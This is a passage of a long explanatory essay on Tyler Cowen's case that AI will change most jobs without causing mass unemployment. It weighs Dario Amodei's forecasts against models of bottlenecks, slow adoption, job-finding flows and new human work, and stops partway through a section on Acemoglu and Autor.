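# Tyler Cowen's objection to forecasts of near-term mass unemployment from AI

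## The job-loss forecasts and Cowen's answer to them

Since 2025, several chief executives inside and outside the AI industry have warned that AI may soon put a large share of office workers out of work. The best-known warning came from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, instead expects AI to change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, because people and institutions adopt it slowly and because new kinds of human work appear as machines take over old tasks.

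The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job. The labor force includes only people who have a job or are looking for one, so a person who gives up looking is no longer counted. Economists have no agreed threshold for mass unemployment, but a sensible one for this dispute is a rate of 10% or more that lasts for years. The low end of Amodei's forecast is 10%, and requiring the rate to last for years excludes ordinary recessions. US unemployment reached about 10% in 1983 and again in 2009, according to Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?*, and it fell back both times.

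### Amodei's forecast of May 2025

Amodei made the forecast in an interview published on 28 May 2025 in *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the American news site Axios. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He named technology, finance, law and consulting among the fields at risk. He gave no probability, and CNN pointed out that he cited no research for the figure of one half.

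In 2025 people used AI models mainly for augmentation, or help with jobs they still did themselves. Amodei expected companies to move toward automation, where the model does the job, in "as little as a couple of years or less". Axios wrote that employers would first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and then replace existing staff with AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks on their own.

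The forecast's claim about jobs could come true without its claim about unemployment. In Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a model of the US economy from September 2026, knowledge workers make up 62.2% of all workers. If, for illustration, one in five of them holds an entry-level job, half of those jobs come to about 6% of all jobs. Losing them would raise unemployment from 4% to roughly 10% only if everyone affected kept looking for work and nobody found any.

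### What 10% growth with 20% unemployed would require

Amodei also described to Axios a scenario he considered very possible, in which AI cures cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year, and "20% of people don't have jobs". Output equals the number of workers times output per worker. If the labor force stays the same size and the share with jobs falls from 96% to 80% while output rises by 10%, output per worker must rise by 1.10 × 96/80 − 1, or 32%.

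Aaron Sojourner, a labor economist at the W. E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, raised this objection in comments to CNN. He said labor productivity would have to jump 30% and called the idea "wildly unprecedented". He noted that productivity grew by only 2% to 3% when computers spread through offices in the 1980s and 1990s.

The 32% figure applies if the whole rise in unemployment happens in one year, which is more extreme than anything Amodei said. If unemployment instead climbs to 20% over five years and the economy grows by 10% a year, output per worker has to rise by about 14% a year, still nearly five times the best rate Sojourner mentioned. At the low end of the forecast, with growth of 2.5% a year and unemployment reaching 10% after five years, the required rise is 3.8% a year, which is high but not outlandish.

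Sojourner's objection is thus much stronger against the companion scenario than against the headline forecast. It also won't persuade anyone who shares Amodei's view of the technology, since a person who expects AI to deliver 10% growth already expects an unprecedented productivity boom. CNN raised the separate question of how the economy could grow so fast if the jobless cannot afford to buy anything. Amodei did not address it in the interview.

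### How Amodei's wording changed

He repeated the forecast at a conference in Washington in September 2025. Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025) reported it alongside a similar remark by Jim Farley, the head of Ford, and said that 20 chief executives Axios journalists had just spoken to were all cutting back hiring plans.

In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed massive job loss first among its warnings. He restated the figure of half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. He also explained why he would bet against the usual recovery. Machines once took over most farm work, and farm workers moved to factories and later their descendants moved to offices. Amodei gave four reasons to doubt that this will happen again:

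- AI improves faster than people can retrain.
- It covers so much mental work that a graduate shut out of finance cannot simply turn to law or consulting, because all of them are shedding the same kind of work.
- It overtakes weaker performers first, and may strand people whose general ability, rather than their particular skill, has lost its market.
- Developers find the gaps in what a model can do and train the next one to close them, often within months, so less leftover work remains for people.

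He sums this up by saying that AI acts as a "general labor substitute for humans", as quoted in Lichtenberg's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*.

In the same essay, Amodei accepts that some companies will take years to adopt AI. He says this is why his forecast extends to five years, though he expects AI capable of doing most jobs to exist well before then. So slow adoption does not by itself contradict him. For Cowen to be right about that period, adoption has to take longer than five years, or new jobs have to appear quickly enough to employ the people who lose their old ones.

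On 5 May 2026, at an event in New York with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, Amodei cited the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century British economist, observed that total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power found more uses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, quotes Amodei applying the idea to labor. If AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time, and they become about ten times as productive. Employment in that job holds steady only if customers also buy ten times as much, which they might do with software but is hard to imagine with tax returns.

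Amodei cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under unusual strain may suffer a "big disruption". Lichtenberg treats the speech as a change of story and wonders whether new evidence or political convenience explains it. The change is smaller than it looks, because Amodei had already used the same 90-and-10 arithmetic in January to describe the middle stage of farm mechanization, before machines took over nearly all the work.

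A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was gloomier again. He saw "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and suggested that it may be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. He rejected the label "prophet of doom" and said he speaks up so that governments and companies can prepare. He gave no percentage or date in his discussion of the economy.

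In a policy paper released with the essay, Anthropic (2026) sorts its proposals for the US government by the severity of unemployment: about 5%, about 10%, and a third tier "exceeding historical peaks". The paper gives no figure for the third tier. The 25% reported in news coverage was Gizmodo's inference from the peak of the Great Depression in 1933. Anthropic's summary page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, refers only to "unprecedented" unemployment. Anthropic doesn't estimate how likely each tier is. It does distinguish a temporary shock, after which the labor market settles down, from a lasting restructuring in which employers want persistently less human labor. Cowen mainly disputes the forecast of a lasting restructuring.

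The warnings have continued. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reported on 25 November that Amodei thinks AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That period would end in late 2031, and a forecast whose deadline moves with each interview can never be proved wrong. The May 2025 version has figures and an end date, so it is the one to test.

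### What Cowen claims and what he grants

Before Amodei's forecast, Cowen had argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that as intelligence becomes plentiful, the economy's other constraints become more limiting. He set out the case on 3 February 2025 in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen 2025), where he guesses that AI will raise economic growth by half a percentage point a year because sluggish institutions and human bottlenecks limit what it can add. The post is about growth and does not forecast unemployment. He concedes at the end that his argument does not rest on pessimism about the models, and that he is about as optimistic about the technology itself as the average of the views he hears, often from people who work on it.

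In July 2025 *The Economist* quoted Cowen in an article on the speed of AI progress. The Marginal Revolution post *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* reproduces the passage. The magazine conceded that a booming economy without workers might be humanity's "ultimate destination", but cited Cowen for the view that change will come more slowly than the technology permits. The quotation from Cowen addresses only what holds AI back, not that destination.

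In May 2026, Cowen told a business audience at the New York Public Library that "AI will not bring mass unemployment", but that it "will change most jobs". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports that Cowen still expected only a modest gain in growth, from 2% to 2.5% a year. He nonetheless thought the adjustment would be painful, and said that virtually everyone will have a job very different from the one they expected. He named Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners as likely losers, people who had spent decades collecting elite credentials. He predicted that those who fall in status will suffer more than those who rise will gain.

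Cowen and Amodei agree surprisingly closely on which fields AI will affect, as both name law, consulting and finance. Amodei worries that junior staff in these fields will lose their jobs, while Cowen expects the partners' standing to fall.

A column for The Free Press, *Seven Ways to Avoid Losing Your Job to AI* (Cowen, 2026), followed on 24 May. In it, Cowen writes that it is "not crazy" to fear losing one's job to AI in the future, and that whether AI is already making jobs scarcer is hotly debated. He offers his advice as a way of "minimizing the time you might spend on the dole", without guarantees, and warns that people who merely write their memos faster will not keep their jobs in the long run, at least at their present pay and conditions. Near the end he still repeats that "there will not be mass unemployment". The column is less reassuring than that conclusion suggests, but it is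 consistent, because an economy can have many individual job losses and pay cuts without a high unemployment rate.

Cowen is answering forecasts like Amodei's, but he does not reply to Amodei by name in any of these statements. The executive he cites in the column is Dimon, who expects to hire more AIs and fewer bankers. Cowen also never says what level of unemployment would count as mass unemployment, or by what date he could be proved wrong, so Amodei's forecast is easier to prove wrong than his.

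### How job losses turn into unemployment

Cowen's growth forecast cannot settle the matter, since 10% unemployment is arithmetically possible in an economy that grows by 2.5%. It helps to look at how people enter and leave unemployment. Let *s* be the job-loss rate, the share of workers who lose or leave a job each month, and *f* the job-finding rate, the share of the unemployed who find one. If *u* is the unemployment rate, then *s*(1 − *u*) of the labor force becomes unemployed each month and *fu* returns to work. The rate stops moving when the two flows are equal, which gives the standard formula:

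*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

The following numbers are illustrative.

| Job-loss rate (monthly) | Job-finding rate (monthly) | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 30% | 4.2% |
| 2.6% | 30% | 8.0% |
| 2.6% | 15% | 14.8% |

Doubling job losses alone leaves unemployment below Amodei's range. Halving the job-finding rate as well raises it to the middle of the range. With *f* at 30%, the monthly loss rate would have to rise to 3.3% and stay there for unemployment to reach 10%. Unemployment would also reach 10% if losses stayed at their usual 1.3% but only 11.7% of the unemployed found work each month, which would lengthen the average search from a little over three months to eight or nine.

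Cowen's two arguments can be interpreted using this formula, though he does not use it himself. Slow adoption keeps *s* down by spreading the job losses over many years, and new human work keeps *f* up by giving people other jobs to take.

By the same formula, a single wave of layoffs is not enough to keep unemployment high. Suppose AI destroyed 6% of all jobs in one month and then no more. If 30% of the unemployed still found work each month, about nine-tenths of the extra unemployment would be gone after six months. In practice they would find work more slowly, because so many people with similar skills would be looking at once. Amodei's second reason, the breadth of AI, amounts to an argument that *f* will fall.

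Anthropic's economists built their September 2026 model around the same difficulty, that people who must change occupation take a long time to find work. They worked through three scenarios to 2030. In the middle one, AI can do half of all knowledge work and growth doubles, yet unemployment stays within its historical range. Unemployment passes typical recession levels only in the extreme scenario, where it reaches 11.9% across the economy. In that scenario, the economy grows 15% a year, and AI does nearly all knowledge tasks by itself while creating essentially no new ones for people. Amodei's own company's economists therefore reached even the low end of his range only by assuming very fast adoption and almost no new knowledge work to replace the old. Anthropic acknowledges that the model leaves out business cycles and policy responses, and that some of the economists who reviewed it regarded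 the extreme case as a thought experiment. Lichtenberg reports that Peter McCrory, one of the model's developers, had argued in July that AI had not materially raised US unemployment.

The distinction between *s* and *f* is less clear for young people. A company that stops recruiting graduates dismisses nobody, so *s* does not change. But graduates find work more slowly, so *f* falls, and this is the first step in the sequence Axios described. Slow adoption protects them only if employers wait until the AI works before freezing hiring, and some may not wait. Graduates who stop looking for work are not counted in the unemployment rate. For such reasons, Anthropic recommends that governments also watch labor force participation (the share of adults who work or look for work), underemployment, wages and the share of national income that goes to labor.

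## Why Cowen expects slow adoption

Slow adoption would spread job losses over many years. Cowen's reasons for expecting it appear in the February 2025 post, a list of nine short points, and in interviews before and since. Most of them rest on the idea that AI makes intelligence cheap while everything else a business needs improves at its old pace.

### Slow sectors and cost disease

Cowen starts from cost disease, which the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. Performing a string quartet still takes four players half an hour, as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with what they could earn in industries where output per worker has risen. Concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods as a result. If people keep buying from a sector with slow productivity growth despite its rising prices, it takes a growing share of their spending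 and lowers the economy's average productivity growth more.

Cowen expects the same sectors to be the last to use AI well. In his interview with Patel, he guessed that government consumption makes up 18% of the US economy, health care almost 20% and education 6–7%, and that nonprofits bring the total to about half. Lichtenberg reports that in May 2026 Cowen put government, higher education, health care and nonprofits at 40–50% of GDP and said they would be "very slow to adjust". The categories overlap, since many hospitals and universities are nonprofits, so the lower figure is safer. These institutions also face little competition. A university that ignores AI does not go bankrupt the next year, and Cowen told Patel that replacing such institutions would take about 30 years.

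Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. He argued that barbers' wages rise because barbers could take other jobs, but AI might supply every barbershop with a thousand times the staff. Cowen replied that the barber is only one example of his broader point that the inputs AI does not make plentiful limit output.

### Bottlenecks and the O-ring model

Cowen's example is the drug industry. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would still be limited by how fast the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines in the United States, until the agency changed how it works. If it could review 50 drugs a year, it would make only 50 decisions a year even with 500 candidates. Patients would benefit somewhat, because companies could submit the best 50.

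Cowen lists bottlenecks besides regulation, including energy, slow adopters and employees who hate AI. He told Patel that political opposition will grow once AI visibly changes how people live. He also pointed out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, even though the knowledge needed to supply it is not scarce.

His third point applies the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. As Cowen uses it, the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole team. In basketball, for example, opponents keep shooting over the weakest defender however good the other four are. Cowen thinks that in the fields where AI does best, the weakest member of the team will soon be a human, so much of any further improvement in AI will be wasted.

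Cowen's version, in which the worst step limits the whole process, is stricter than Kremer's, which multiplies the quality of the steps together. If a process has ten steps that each go right 90% of the time, Kremer's formula gives a success rate of 35%. If AI makes nine of the steps perfect and a person still does the tenth at 90%, the rate rises to 90%. Under Cowen's rule nothing improves, because the worst step is as bad as before. Real workplaces fall somewhere between the two, and Cowen limits his claim to "some settings".

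### Electricity and the half-point guess

Cowen notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. He expects AI to be quicker, but says new technologies have usually spread more slowly than even very well-informed people predicted. Manufacturers had arranged their machines around shafts and belts driven by one central engine, so they gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt the floor to give each machine its own. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* puts the interval between the invention of electric motors and the transformation of factory production at about fifty years.

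People have taken up AI much faster than that. In *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, an interview for the software company Sana, founder Joel Hellermark told Cowen that probably more than half of knowledge workers had begun to use AI within two or three years, and asked why this had not shown up in the economy. Cowen answered that growth statistics measure radical technologies badly, because it is hard to put a number on something like a cure that did not exist before. He had earlier given another reason, that people at work use AI for what he calls freelancing. An employee who finishes a four-hour memo in ten minutes keeps the time saved, and the company produces no more than before. To gain from AI, the company has to redesign the work, and Cowen thinks that in most sectors nobody yet knows how.

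These delays are the main reason he guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. He also cites the historical record, since US growth has rarely strayed far from 2% for long, and market prices, which he says don't reflect expectations of a rapid transformation. In the Sana interview he cited a precedent for his estimate, the rise of about half a point in US productivity growth between 1995 and 1998, when companies adopted better software and inventory systems. He agreed that AI is far better than the software of the 1990s but said its quality is not the constraint.

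The extra half point of annual growth adds up slowly. After 30 years, an economy growing at 2.5% a year is about 16% larger than one growing at 2%. Cowen's guess is also surprisingly low for the sectors that do adopt AI. If half the economy gains nothing, the other half needs only one extra percentage point of growth a year to produce his figure. A reader could accept everything he says about universities and hospitals and still expect software, finance and retail to gain more than one point.

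### The mathematics of weak links

Economists usually model bottlenecks with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If all tasks have equal weight and *A* is the productivity of each task, output is

*Y* = [average of *A*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ = 0.5, both exponents equal −1, and *Y* becomes the harmonic mean of *A*, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/*A*. If *A* starts at 1 for every task and half the tasks become infinitely productive, their 1/*A* falls to zero, the average falls to one half, and output doubles. If 90% do, the average falls to one tenth and output rises tenfold.

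Most of the gain comes well before productivity in the improved tasks becomes infinite. Making half the tasks ten times as productive multiplies output by 1.82, and making them a hundred times as productive multiplies it by 1.98. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the same result for an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings, where writing a hundred times faster may merely double total output. The same calculation shows cost disease, because after the tenfold improvement the improved tasks' share of spending falls from 50% to 9%, and the rest goes to the tasks that have not changed.

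The results depend heavily on σ:

| Share of tasks made infinitely productive | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 2.7 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 7.2 times |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited |

These figures assume that no workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. Suppose instead that people did all the work at the start, and that everyone freed from the automated 90% took up the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already doing them. Each remaining task would then have ten times the labor, and with σ = 0.5 output would rise a hundredfold instead of tenfold. So even the growth forecast depends partly on how well displaced workers find other work.

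### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) attach dates to this model in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, which treats the economy as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Companies switch a task to machines when machines become cheaper. Productivity does not jump at the switch, because the two cost the same at that moment, but it rises afterwards as the machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950, US private business would have missed at least 87% of its later productivity growth. In the model, research is also automated, so automation produces ideas that speed up further automation.

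In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), growth accelerates very slowly. The abstract, which Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution in February, put output 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. Jones and Tonetti marked those numbers as preliminary, and their draft of 29 March lowered the gain by 2060 to 13%. In that draft, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Cowen is more optimistic. He expects AI to add half a percentage point to annual growth, which from 2026 would make the economy about 18% larger by 2060.

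The March draft also has a second scenario, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth then passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard the two scenarios as extremes and expect a mix of both. Cowen's half point is close to the slow extreme, which assumes that automation with AI will continue at its past pace. People worried about AI dispute that assumption. In a reply, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor gives the fastest scenario's growth rate in 2040 as 13%, but expects at least 30% by then because of a belief that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

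The historical estimates are shaky too. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT what fraction of each task machines did in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

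They also calculate the effect of AI doing all cognitive work, which they take to be one third of GDP, with infinite productivity. With σ = 0.3, output would rise by about 19%. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), even this would take a few decades. With σ = 0.75, output would more than triple. The calculation leaves out anything the former office workers might go on to do, so a small rise in GDP need not mean that few people lose their jobs.

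### Why automating half a job may save no time

Philip Trammell, an economist who studies the effects of advanced AI, offers a different reason for slow gains. In a passage that Cowen reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (February 2026), Trammell describes a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it, say four hours on each. AI takes over the writing, but the programmer now has to debug unfamiliar code. If debugging takes one and a half times as long as before, the job takes six hours. If it takes twice as long, the job still takes eight hours and AI has saved no time. If AI later learns to debug as well, all eight hours disappear at once.

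Trammell's working paper, *Workflows and Automation*, generalizes this. Employers bundle tasks into jobs partly because doing one task makes a worker better at the next. Automating the first few tasks in a bundle therefore adds little, and automating the rest adds much more.

As evidence, Trammell cites *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could use a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions to both. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

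The group with AI took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The four who had the assistant write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%.

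The experiment supports Trammell's premise that people who write code themselves become better at finding errors in it. It doesn't test his conclusion, because nobody timed the participants debugging AI-written code. The small time saving is also sensitive to the experiment's design. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin then gave everyone hints on Python syntax, which removed one of the difficulties AI had been solving. They also acknowledge that typing questions takes less time with agents than with a chat assistant, and they cite a study in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 55.5% faster.

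Faster coding may run into a bottleneck at a later stage. MIT Sloan describes research finding that, after AI coding tools became widely available, app downloads and reviews did not keep pace with software output. The researchers suggest that developers still have to test and polish an app and find people who want it.

### Patel's and Mowshowitz's replies

Patel's main objection is that anyone could have made Cowen's argument before the Industrial Revolution. A farmer in 2000 BC, told that growth would one day be ten or a hundred times faster, could have listed bottlenecks too, and he would have been wrong. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would have agreed it would take a long time. This supports his view that change will be slow, since the farmer would have waited more than three thousand years, but Cowen thereby concedes that bottlenecks are eventually overcome.

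Patel then raised the example of China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Cowen replied that China had started from an income of around $200 per head. Poor countries can grow quickly by copying what rich ones already do, but the United States has no country ahead of it to copy. Still, China's institutions and workforce absorbed a lot of new technology quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can only adapt slowly.

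Cowen is least convincing on whether more workers would raise growth. Patel asked what would happen if the world's labor force doubled overnight, and Cowen was not sure that growth would change noticeably. He agreed, however, that a world with a tenth of today's population could not sustain today's economy. He called this asymmetry odd and said that shrinking an organization can destroy it, while enlarging it does not bring proportional gains. That may be true of companies, but he offered little evidence that it holds for whole economies.

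Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and its risks, answered the interview almost line by line. He thinks Cowen's position makes sense only if AI barely improves on its current form. He accuses Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, which is to assume that the world needs only a limited amount of thinking. The term is modeled on the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. He grants that energy could become a bottleneck, but says the economy would have to grow a great deal before energy ran short.

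The charge of a fallacy is too strong, because Cowen claims only that extra intelligence is worth less and less, and the weak-link formula supports that for any σ below 1. Mowshowitz has a stronger case when he questions the size of Cowen's estimate. Patel recorded the interview in 2024, before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and Cowen was still giving the same half-point estimate in 2026, after two more years of rapid progress. That is consistent if the quality of AI is not the constraint, but it also means that no advance in AI alone would change his mind. He told Sana that he would change his mind if sluggish institutions rushed to build AI into their work. He sees no logical barrier to that but thinks it highly unlikely.

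### When AI replaces whole workers

The bottlenecks in Cowen's post are mostly people who have to work alongside AI. If AI can do an entire job, nobody needs to debug its code or keep up with it, and a new company could run on AI from the start instead of persuading its staff to change. Hellermark raised a version of this point with Cowen, using call centers as his example. Cowen agreed that they will be much more fully automated within ten years, but said they are a small part of the economy. He said some sectors may remove people entirely, but "not most of the economy for the next 20 or 30 years". New companies will often have to displace old ones, which he thinks can take a generation.

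Weak links also make output grow much faster near the end of automation than at the beginning. In the table above, with σ = 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Trammell expects the same pattern within a single job. Cowen accepts this, writing of Trammell's example that the phrase "…and then all at once" still applies, but he added, "But when?"

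The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, gave early dates for advanced AI in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. The forecasters in the update all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one AI company.

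These dates are for what AI will be able to do, and Cowen has said that he defers to AI experts on that. But he told Patel that AI experts are "basically totally wrong" about how fast new technologies spread, and on that question he trusts the people who study diffusion. Most of their evidence, however, concerns technologies such as electricity, which needed people to operate them and reorganize work around them. If AI matches top experts by the start of 2028, companies will have a little over two years to replace staff with it before the period covered by Amodei's forecast ends in May 2030.

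## Why Cowen expects new human work

Unemployment stays low if people who lose their jobs soon find new ones, however fast companies replace staff. Cowen expects them to, because AI makes some kinds of human work more valuable while it takes over others.

### Cowen's examples

Cowen has for years collected unusual occupations on Marginal Revolution under the title "Those new service sector jobs". They include professional mermaids, pillow fighters and "Strava jockeys", who are paid to log runs on other people's accounts in the exercise app Strava. A February entry (Marginal Revolution, 2026) was about people who earn money by closing the doors of Waymo's driverless cars. When a passenger leaves a door open, there is no driver to shut it, so automating the driving created a small job that few would have predicted. The example is weak evidence about how many jobs automation will create, though,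 because closing a door takes seconds while a taxi driver works all day, and self-closing doors would end the job.

His other examples are much larger. On the podcast EconTalk, in an episode recorded on 24 February (Hoover Institution, 2026), Cowen named energy, because AI needs so much of it, and biomedical trials, because somebody has to test the drugs that AI proposes. He also expects more lawyers, at least in government, because AI will require many new laws. Part of him thinks AI would write those laws better, but he doubts that people will let it.

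In *@tylercowen on why AI creates more jobs than it destroys*, a clip posted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Cowen says that the electricity grid will take 20 to 40 years to fix and that AI cannot do it alone. He adds, without giving a date, that he would not be surprised if care of the elderly one day made up 15–20% of all jobs, since old people will want human company as well as robots. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so that share would mean 24 to 32 million carers.

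In the May column, Cowen adds two kinds of work that serve AI directly. He advises readers to run experiments, on anything from battery designs to wildlife conservation, and to gather data that no model has yet been trained on, such as historical archives and accounts of laboratory procedures. He also thinks health care could grow from slightly under 20% of the US economy to more than 30% within several decades, and that a richer public with more free time will pay for more athletes and comedians.

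In most of these cases, AI makes ideas easier to produce, which raises the value of the human work needed to make them useful. The steps that require this work are the same bottlenecks that slow adoption. But a bottleneck creates jobs only if someone pays to expand its capacity. If the FDA did not speed up its reviews, new drug candidates might lengthen the queue without creating many more jobs for testers.

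Cowen admits that nobody can list the jobs of the future, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have foreseen podcasters. He relies instead on a version of Say's law, the general argument that producing more goods also generates the income people use to buy them. That is a good reason to expect total spending to hold up, but it does not show that people will spend the money on human labor.

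### Messy jobs and the human element

Two economists whom Cowen praises have tried to explain why they would. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics argues that the safest jobs are "messy" ones, which combine many tasks that affect each other. His example, in Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026), is the head of engineering at a factory, who decides whom to hire and which machines to buy, and negotiates with workers and superiors about how to install them. Even an AI excellent at most of these tasks could not walk the floor and talk a manager into redesigning a production process. Cowen made messy jobs the first recommendation in his column.

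In July, Garicano set out the theory in a talk summarized in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026). Each job has an autonomy threshold, the level of ability at which AI can do the work alone. AI helps the worker until it reaches that threshold, as cruise control helps a driver, and then replaces the worker. Messier jobs have higher thresholds. Garicano thinks that only a few percent of jobs consist of clean, easily checked tasks, and that most careers are in a "messy middle".

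Garicano's main evidence is radiologists. In Mounk's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he says they spend only 30% of their time looking at scans and are in strong demand despite old predictions that AI would replace them. But his theory also implies that pay can collapse even when a job survives, because companies can reorganize a messy job so that AI does the separable parts, leaving a "shell" that many more people can fill.

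Cowen told *Fortune* that Alex Imas, a behavioral economist at the University of Chicago, is ["right about many things"]. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that as people grow richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services where the human being is part of the value, such as teaching, nursing and hospitality. He calls this the relational sector. He cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75% of the historical movement of spending between sectors, and changing prices for the rest. In 2022 the richest fifth of US households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

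In one of Imas's experiments, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of a print made with AI by 21%, apparently because bidders felt a machine could always make another.

The spending data are less conclusive than they look. Rich households may pay for private schools to secure good university places rather than to have human teachers. They can also choose only from what exists today, and future machine-made products could attract the money instead, as recorded music did when it replaced many live musicians. Imas argues that the relational sector will be large enough to keep workers' share of national income well above zero, but he does not claim that the share will stay at its present level. He is more worried about poor countries, whose economies depend on making commodities for rich ones.

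### How automation can cut jobs without fast growth

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and Pascual Restrepo built the standard model of these effects. The economist Noah Smith quotes their 2019 summary in his newsletter, Noahpinion. The displacement effect lowers demand for labor when machines take over tasks. The productivity effect raises demand for labor in the tasks that people still do, because cheaper production makes the economy richer. The reinstatement effect raises demand for labor further when new tasks appear in which people have the advantage.

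Bank tellers illustrate the productivity effect. After cash machines spread in the 1990s, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13, according to 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more, and the total number of tellers rose for two decades. Tellers also spent more of their time talking to customers.

The productivity effect is strong only if the machines are much cheaper than the people they replace. Suppose workers receive 60% of national income, and machines take over tasks worth 5% of that income, reducing labor's share to 55%. In the simplest version of the model, where every task keeps a fixed share of spending, cutting the cost of those tasks by a fraction *c* multiplies output by about (1/(1 − *c*))^0.05. Total pay is labor's share times output.

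| Cost saving on the automated tasks | Rise in output | Change in total pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | −7.8% |
| 25% | 1.4% | −7.0% |
| 82% | 9.0% | about 0 |
| 90% | 12.2% | +2.9% |

With a saving of 25%, total pay ends 7% lower than it would otherwise have been. If wages do not fall, that means about 7% fewer jobs. Spread over ten years, the gain in output would add less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which few people would notice. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies. Cowen's forecast of modest growth therefore does not by itself rule out job losses, and the case for low unemployment depends on reinstatement. In the same example, new tasks that brought labor's share back to 60% would leave total pay 1.4% higher than at the start.

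Some early evidence suggests that AI is creating new tasks. In a Census Bureau survey that Noahpinion cites, 11% of US firms using AI said it had introduced a task that no one had been doing, and 10% said it had taken over a task an employee used to do. The survey counts firms rather than hours of work, and AI may be doing some of the new tasks itself.

### Acemoglu and Autor on good jobs

Acemoglu rejects Amodei's timetable. In April 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that widespread automation will not come in the next few years (Hemmadi 2026, *Any huge productivity boom from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In June he estimated that companies will profitably automate about 5% of tasks in the near term, which would raise GDP by 1–1.5%. Yet he told *Fortune* that people should be discussing AI's "displacement and unequalizing roles" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu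 on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He thinks workers benefit most when AI lets them offer something that did not exist before, and he doubts that the big AI companies are aiming for that.

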